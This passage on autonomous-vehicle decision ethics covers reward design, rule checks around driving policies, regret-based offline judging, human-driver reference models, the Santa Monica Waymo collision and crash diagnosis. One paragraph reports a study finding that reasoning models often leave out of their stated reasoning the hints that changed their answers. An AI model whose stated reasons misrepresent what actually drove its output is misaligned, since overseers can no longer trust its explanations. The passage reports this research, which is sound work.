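A mistake in the score can do as much damage as a mistake in the simulator. EthicAR's driving reward deducts 15 points for leaving the road, the same as for hitting a pedestrian, whatever the speed of the impact. This reward alone therefore doesn't favour steering onto an empty verge over hitting a person. The separate ethical cost partly corrects this, but it includes the worst-case term that made the Munich planner brake in the original van example even though steering had the lower expected harm.

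A planner that calculates on the spot would make the same mistakes with the same score, but an engineer can correct one number in the planner and see the new choice immediately. A policy has to be retrained, and retraining may also change its behaviour in scenes unrelated to the correction. Engineers should therefore check the score on simple cases, such as the verge and the pedestrian, before training anything on it.

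Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that driving policies trained by reinforcement learning fail when the weather, the traffic or the town differs from what they were trained on. Their policy estimates its own uncertainty and uses this estimate when it adapts to new conditions. In simulated towns it completed more drives and committed fewer infractions than the policies they compared it with. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) takes a similar approach at junctions without traffic lights, training a group of networks to favour low-risk manoeuvres and to estimate how reliable their decisions are.

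Networks trained separately tend to agree on familiar scenes and disagree on strange ones, so a car that uses a group of them can slow down when they disagree. This is useful for fog or an unusual junction, which the car can detect several seconds ahead, but much less so when a pedestrian is already in the road. The networks may also agree and all be wrong, because they learned from the same data. If that data includes no people lying on the ground, they may all classify such a person as a bag.

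Finally, nobody can read a policy's reasons from its millions of weights. A planner that calculates expected harm records the probabilities and severities behind its choice, so an investigator can check them for errors. Models that reason in words seem to offer what Goodall wanted from his third phase, but the words may not describe what produced the manoeuvre. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, tested this on chatbots by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Nvidia's researchers had a related problem with Alpamayo-R1, and used further training to make its trajectories match its stated reasons more often.

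Engineers can learn a lot about a policy by testing it, even without an explanation of its decisions. They can rerun the van example with the cyclist a metre further away, or a child in place of the adult, and record when the manoeuvre changes. If the car steers differently when only the pedestrian's skin colour changes, the policy is faulty, regardless of any explanation. These tests reveal only the faults that somebody thinks to test for, but questioning a human driver has the same limitation.

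### Putting rules around the policy

Goodall's second phase kept rules as limits on what the network could do, and engineers can do the same in a car. The policy selects a manoeuvre, and a simpler program checks it against a few rules before the car carries it out. If the manoeuvre breaks a rule, the car does something safe instead, usually braking in lane. Waymo's system, for instance, has a separate layer that checks the trajectories its networks generate. Such a check could use the safe distances in RSS as its rules.

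This check differs from EthicAR's limit, which restricts the average risk during training and can't stop a particular manoeuvre on the road. It is also faster than a full search, because it examines one proposal instead of hundreds. But its rules need careful wording. Goodall notes that Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human, would prohibit sudden braking if taken literally, because it can give passengers whiplash.

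Suppose the check in the van example has two rules. The car must brake as hard as it can for anyone in its path, and it may leave its lane only if its sensors show that the next lane is empty. With the corrected figures, braking in lane has an expected harm of 0.10. Steering has an expected harm of 0.13 if the cyclist is there and 0.03 if she is not. The table shows what happens to six proposals from the policy and the regret of the car's final action in each case.

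| The policy's proposal | The check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards a cyclist whom the sensors have detected | Blocks it; the car brakes in lane | 0 |
| Carry on without braking | Blocks it; the car brakes in lane | 0 |
| Brake in lane when the next lane is empty | Allows it | 0.07 |
| Steer towards a cyclist whom the sensors have missed | Allows it | 0.03 |
| Pass the parked van at 50 km/h, before anyone appears | Allows it | Up to 0.10 |
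| Steer left because three pedestrians have stepped out, not one | Blocks it; the car brakes in lane | 0.10 |

The check is most valuable in the second row. Without it, the car would hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h, with a harm of about 0.73 on the same curve. It also stops the policy from steering towards a cyclist in plain view. A policy can make either mistake in an unfamiliar scene, and the check works without identifying the cause.

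The check can't catch the third mistake because it always permits braking in lane, even when steering would be much better. In the fourth row, the check relies on the same sensors as the policy, so it has the same blind spot. In the last row, the policy is right and the check makes the outcome worse. If each of the three pedestrians faces the same risks as the one in the original scene, braking has an expected harm of 0.30 and steering about 0.20.

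Engineers can reduce this regret by giving the check the same margin as the braking rule, so that the car steers whenever steering has less than half the expected harm of braking, whatever the policy proposes. In the third row, the car would then steer into the empty lane. It would still brake for the three pedestrians, because the expected harm of steering (0.20) is more than half that of braking (0.30), unless engineers trusted the estimates enough to narrow the margin. In the fourth row, the car would need a sensor that can detect the cyclist. To prevent the crash in the fifth row, the check would need a rule that applies before anyone is in the road, such as a lower speed beside parked vans.

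## Testing whether a car's choices are good enough

The regrets in the last table are exact only because the van example's probabilities are invented. On a real road, nobody knows the expected harm of the manoeuvre a car chose, or of the best one it could have chosen. Engineers can estimate both afterwards by replaying the recorded scene on a large computer with no deadline. They can also compare the car with a model of a good human driver, count crashes across a fleet, or investigate a single crash. A car can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

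### Replaying scenes with time to spare

An offline judge is a program that scores the car's choice after the event. It calculates the regret of the manoeuvre the car made, and it can use facts discovered later, such as the presence of a child on the back of a bicycle.

Suppose the judge replays 1,000 van examples, using the harm figures from before the correction for tyre grip. In 100 of them, the cyclist is carrying a child whom the car's sensors cannot detect. The expected harm of braking in lane is 0.100 in every scene, while that of steering is 0.095 if the cyclist is alone and 0.170 if she is carrying a child.

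| Planner | What it does | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes | Brakes 1,000 times | 900 × 0.005 = 4.5 |
| Calculates, but ignores unseen passengers | Steers 1,000 times | 100 × 0.070 = 7.0 |
| Calculates, and allows for unseen passengers | Brakes 1,000 times | 900 × 0.005 = 4.5 |

The third planner brakes because one cyclist in ten carries a child, and braking is the better choice once more than one in 15 does. In these scenes, the most careful calculation does no better than the simplest rule, and the careless calculation does worse than both.

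The third planner has a regret of 4.5 because its sensors can't tell the two kinds of cyclist apart, and no planner with those sensors could be expected to do better. Engineers can find out how much of a planner's regret comes from its decisions, rather than from missing information, by running the judge again with only the facts that the car had. On that evidence, steering has an expected harm of 0.1025, which is 0.0025 more than braking, or 2.5 over the 1,000 scenes. The second planner's regret of 7.0 is therefore made up of 2.5 from ignoring a known risk, which better software can remove, and 4.5 from missing information, which only a better sensor can reduce.

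The judge may have more information about the scene than the car did, but it shouldn't use how the scene ended. If the pedestrian happened to freeze, steering would look perfect, even if she had been just as likely to run on into the car's new path. The judge therefore has to average over the ways the scene might have continued. It needs its own prediction model to do this, because the recording shows only how people responded to the manoeuvre the car made.

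That model can have the same faults as the car's. Once the calculation includes the effect of steering on impact speed, braking is better in all 1,000 scenes. A judge that left this effect out would still assign 4.5 of regret to the planner that always brakes, although braking was the correct choice every time.

The judge also needs a harm scale, and people disagree about harm scales. The figures above make hitting the cyclist five times as bad as hitting the pedestrian. Suppose the planners behave as before, but the judge uses another ratio from the range of 3 to 8 that reasonable people might accept:

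| How much worse it is to hit the cyclist | Regret of always braking | Regret of always steering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 31.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 times | 0 | 52.0 |

The ranking of the two planners depends on the ratio. Low regret on one scale shows that a planner chooses well by that scale despite limited time and information, but not that the scale is right. A manufacturer could partly address this by publishing regret for several scales, since a choice with low regret on all of them should satisfy people who disagree about the ratio.

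### Comparing the car with a careful human driver

Researchers can often compare a car with a human driver without agreeing on a scale of harm. If both would hit the same person, the slower impact is better on any reasonable scale. But they can't put a real driver through the same emergency hundreds of times, so Waymo compares its software with models of human drivers.

Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), a model of an imaginary driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. It mainly predicts when such a driver would respond, measuring response time from the moment traffic stops behaving as the driver expected.

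*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in simulations based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts where the simulated driver had to respond to somebody else's dangerous behaviour, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and had the lower risk in every case.

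This is a fairly demanding comparison because, as Scanlon and colleagues note, no real driver is always attentive. But the difference is only two crashes out of 16, and Waymo employees were testing Waymo's product. The simulations also begin once the conflict exists, so they don't measure how well each driver would have avoided it.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which it had developed with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). It also predicts what a careful driver would do, including whether to brake, swerve or combine the two. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which people act to keep surprise low. A driver expects and prefers to keep moving, stay in lane and hit nothing.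 At each small step in time, the model does the following:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing. It cannot detect very slow growth.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey traffic rules. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model relies less on that assumption and also considers paths on which the vehicle goes on breaking the rule.
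3. It checks its current plan against those paths. The worse the plan looks, the faster a running total of surprise goes up.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it tries out a limited number of new plans. It picks the one that best balances avoiding a collision against keeping its speed and lane and not braking or steering harshly. Plans that would reveal more about the situation also get some credit.
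5. It carries out the first step of its plan. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The model took 0.6 seconds to detect this and another 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise to change its plan. Including the foot movement, its total response time was 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to match how people behaved in two kinds of emergency, when a vehicle ahead braked and when an oncoming vehicle drifted into the driver's lane. They then tested the same settings on a third kind, in which a car at a junction turned into the driver's path. In a driving simulator, 26 people faced each of two versions of this scene, and the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This third result is the most convincing because the researchers hadn't fitted the model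 to it.

The model also reproduces human failures. In the hardest version of the oncoming-vehicle scene, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When it could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. So a car could match this "careful and competent" driver and still crash four times in five in that scene, even though more computing would have prevented many of the crashes. Passing the human test there is therefore little evidence that the car's regret is low.

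Schumann and colleagues also tried a version that predicted a single path for the other vehicle, with no uncertainty. It steered early and avoided every collision in the oncoming-vehicle scenes. But they point out that this was better only in hindsight, since the same swerve could have caused a crash if the other driver had turned back into his own lane. An offline judge that scores only the recorded outcome makes the mistake of ignoring this risk.

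ReD has three gaps that matter for the van example. Schumann and colleagues validated it only against other vehicles, and they say it needs further work to represent how drivers detect a pedestrian coming from the side. They also want better methods for road users hidden behind obstacles. Finally, the model measures collision severity by impact speed, so it doesn't account for how much more easily a cyclist gets hurt than someone in a car. A car that beats ReD is better at avoiding collisions than a careful human, but it may still be bad at choosing between two people. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can look for other gaps.

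### The Santa Monica collision

The argument about the Waymo robotaxi that hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is largely about which human driver to compare it with. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queueing near her school at about 8:30 am. She crossed the road quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The empty robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

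Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car had slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). It doesn't name the model, which was probably NIEON, since the ReD paper came out months later.

The claim is plausible. If the robotaxi and the human both braked at 8 m/s², the human would hit at 14 mph instead of 6 by braking about a quarter of a second later. People typically take much longer than that to react to a surprise. The benefit is also large, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

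But the imaginary human driver in Waymo's comparison also approaches at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, objects to this in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argues that a careful, competent driver would have allowed for the chaos of a school drop-off or taken another route, and would never have needed a panic stop. He adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, asks Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she came out.

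Rough arithmetic supports Koopman, assuming that the girl appeared at the same distance whatever the car's speed, that the robotaxi's brakes engaged 0.3 seconds later, and that the human needed another quarter of a second.

| Driver | Speed on approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Robotaxi | 15 mph | Stops about 0.6 m short |
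| Attentive human | 12 mph | Stops about 0.6 m short |

On these figures, a human who approached 5 mph more slowly would have done better than the robotaxi, despite slower reactions. The robotaxi needed to be only 2 mph slower. An act utilitarian would weigh this benefit against the delay. Driving 100 m at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds, and this car had no passengers to delay. Even a small chance of a child stepping out would probably have justified the lower speed.

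The speed limit doesn't settle the question. The NTSB says the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The car may have obeyed both limits, since a car can accelerate gently from 15 to 17 mph in about 20 feet. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that it had probably been speeding moments earlier, which is also possible.

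William Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, defends the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He says that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. He and Koopman may both be right, since a car can drive better than most parents outside a school and still be less cautious than a careful driver.

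Neither federal agency had published a conclusion from its investigation by September 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's inquiry into the car's caution, describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's later account, which draws on video, places it in the queue. The NTSB's findings are still preliminary and don't include a probable cause.

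### What fleet crash rates can show

Cars that slow down in time have fewer emergencies, so a fleet's crash rate reflects how cautiously its cars approach hazards. But the cars must drive a very long way before that rate is reliable.

Goodall gives a table of the distances, based on calculations by Bryant Walker Smith. If an automated car were no better than the US average of one crash every 160,000 miles, its chance of driving n miles without a crash would be e^(−n/160,000), which falls to 1% when n is about 4.6 times 160,000. A car that gets that far without a crash is therefore better than the average vehicle, with 99% confidence. The same method gives these distances:

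| Vehicles and crashes | Miles per crash | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all crashes | 160,000 | 725,000 |
| All vehicles, fatal crashes | 65 million | 300 million |
| Heavy trucks, all crashes | 567,000 | 2.6 million |
| Heavy trucks, fatal crashes | 52 million | 241 million |

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by August 2026. That is too few to pass the test for fatal crashes, which requires 300 million miles with no fatal crash, or about 430 million with one. The table counts every vehicle involved in a crash, whoever caused it. By that count, Waymo had a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

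Less severe crashes are common enough to compare directly. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo researchers found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than for human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99% (Kusano et al., 2025). They also found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. In its own later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

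Outside researchers also find a large difference. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, that driverless Waymos were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. Waymo's rate covers roughly 50 million miles, which implies about 64 crashes. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

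The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often.

The 68% figure depends partly on human judgement. Companies must report even very light contact to the federal government, while ordinary drivers often tell nobody about a scrape. Waymo says the change in speed was less than 1 mph in 43% of its reported crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the crash descriptions and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of crashes across all the companies in the study qualified, including the doubtful ones.

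None of these figures measures how well a car chooses when it has to hit somebody. At the insurance institute's rates, robotaxis would have 128 crashes in 100 million miles. Suppose, for illustration, that the average crash causes harm of 0.05, and that in one of the 128 the car must hit one of two people. If the wrong choice adds 0.10, a fleet that always chose wrongly would cause total harm of 6.5 instead of 6.4. Nobody could detect that difference in the statistics, because chance typically moves a count of 128 by about 11 in either direction.

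Given the same numbers, an act utilitarian may still care more about the total harm than about the forced choice. The human drivers' crashes would do a harm of 20.3, so replacing the drivers with robotaxis would prevent about 14, while perfect judgement in the forced choice would prevent another 0.1. Avoiding two more ordinary crashes would do as much good as that perfect judgement. The wrong choice would still be a wrong act, but putting the fleet on the road and deciding what the engineers should work on next are also acts to be judged by their consequences.

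### Finding the fault in a single crash

To find out what to repair, engineers have to reconstruct individual crashes, because statistics don't identify the fault. They can do this only if the car kept the right records. A planner may choose badly because it used a wrong fact, a wrong forecast or a wrong weighting of harms, or because it found the right answer too late. Engineers can test for each fault by correcting one stage of the software and rerunning the scene with the other stages unchanged.

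| Possible fault | Records needed | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Raw sensor data, and the list of objects the software made from it | Correct the list |
| Wrong forecast | Every predicted path, with its probability | Use probabilities that fit similar past scenes |
| Wrong weighting | The harm scores of all trajectories, including the rejected ones | Use different harm figures |
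| Late answer | The time of each step, from sensor reading to brake pressure | Remove the deadline |

If the rerun produces a better manoeuvre, the stage the engineers changed was at least part of the problem. A crash can have several causes, as in Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification of the woman and then waited a second before acting. In such cases, engineers may have to correct two stages together before the choice improves.

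Suppose the car in the van example steers left and hits a cyclist carrying a child the sensors didn't detect. The log shows one person on the bicycle and no allowance for a second. If engineers rerun the decision with the child added to the list of objects, the planner brakes. It also brakes if they leave the list alone and set the probability that a cyclist is carrying a child to one in ten. Both reruns reveal a fault, but only the second leads to a repair, because no change to the software will let those sensors detect the child.

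A bad outcome doesn't prove that the planner made a mistake. If it correctly estimated a 15% chance of hitting the cyclist, it will hit her in about 15 of 100 such scenes. To check the estimate, engineers have to collect many cases in which the planner gave an event a 15% chance and count how often the event happened. It takes over a thousand cases to distinguish a true rate of 15% from one of 17%, but only about ten to distinguish it from 40%. Fortunately, the large errors, which are easier to detect, also add the most expected harm. Ordinary driving supplies plenty of forecasts to check, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, although people may behave differently in an emergency.

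The wrong fact sometimes comes from outside the car. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car sent a remote worker a message to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. An investigator who had only the sensor data and the car's path might have blamed the perception software. The message log shows that the car had stopped correctly and that the worker made the error, though the engineers who let one mistaken answer override the sensors arguably share the blame.

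Diagnosis also has to continue after a repair. In 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis were running school bus stop signs. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the date of the fix.

Outsiders rarely have the records to do any of this. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the public version of the federal report on the Santa Monica collision. It lists a speed of 6 mph and a minor injury, with the exact date and street names redacted, which is too little information to identify a faulty forecast.

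Waymo's logs would show when the software first detected the girl and how soon the brakes engaged. They might also show what probability the software had assigned, before she appeared, to a child coming out from between the queueing cars. If that probability was close to zero, the forecast was at fault. If it was realistic and the planner still set the speed at 17 mph, the planner gave too much weight to a delay of a second or two, or too little to the risk of hitting a child.
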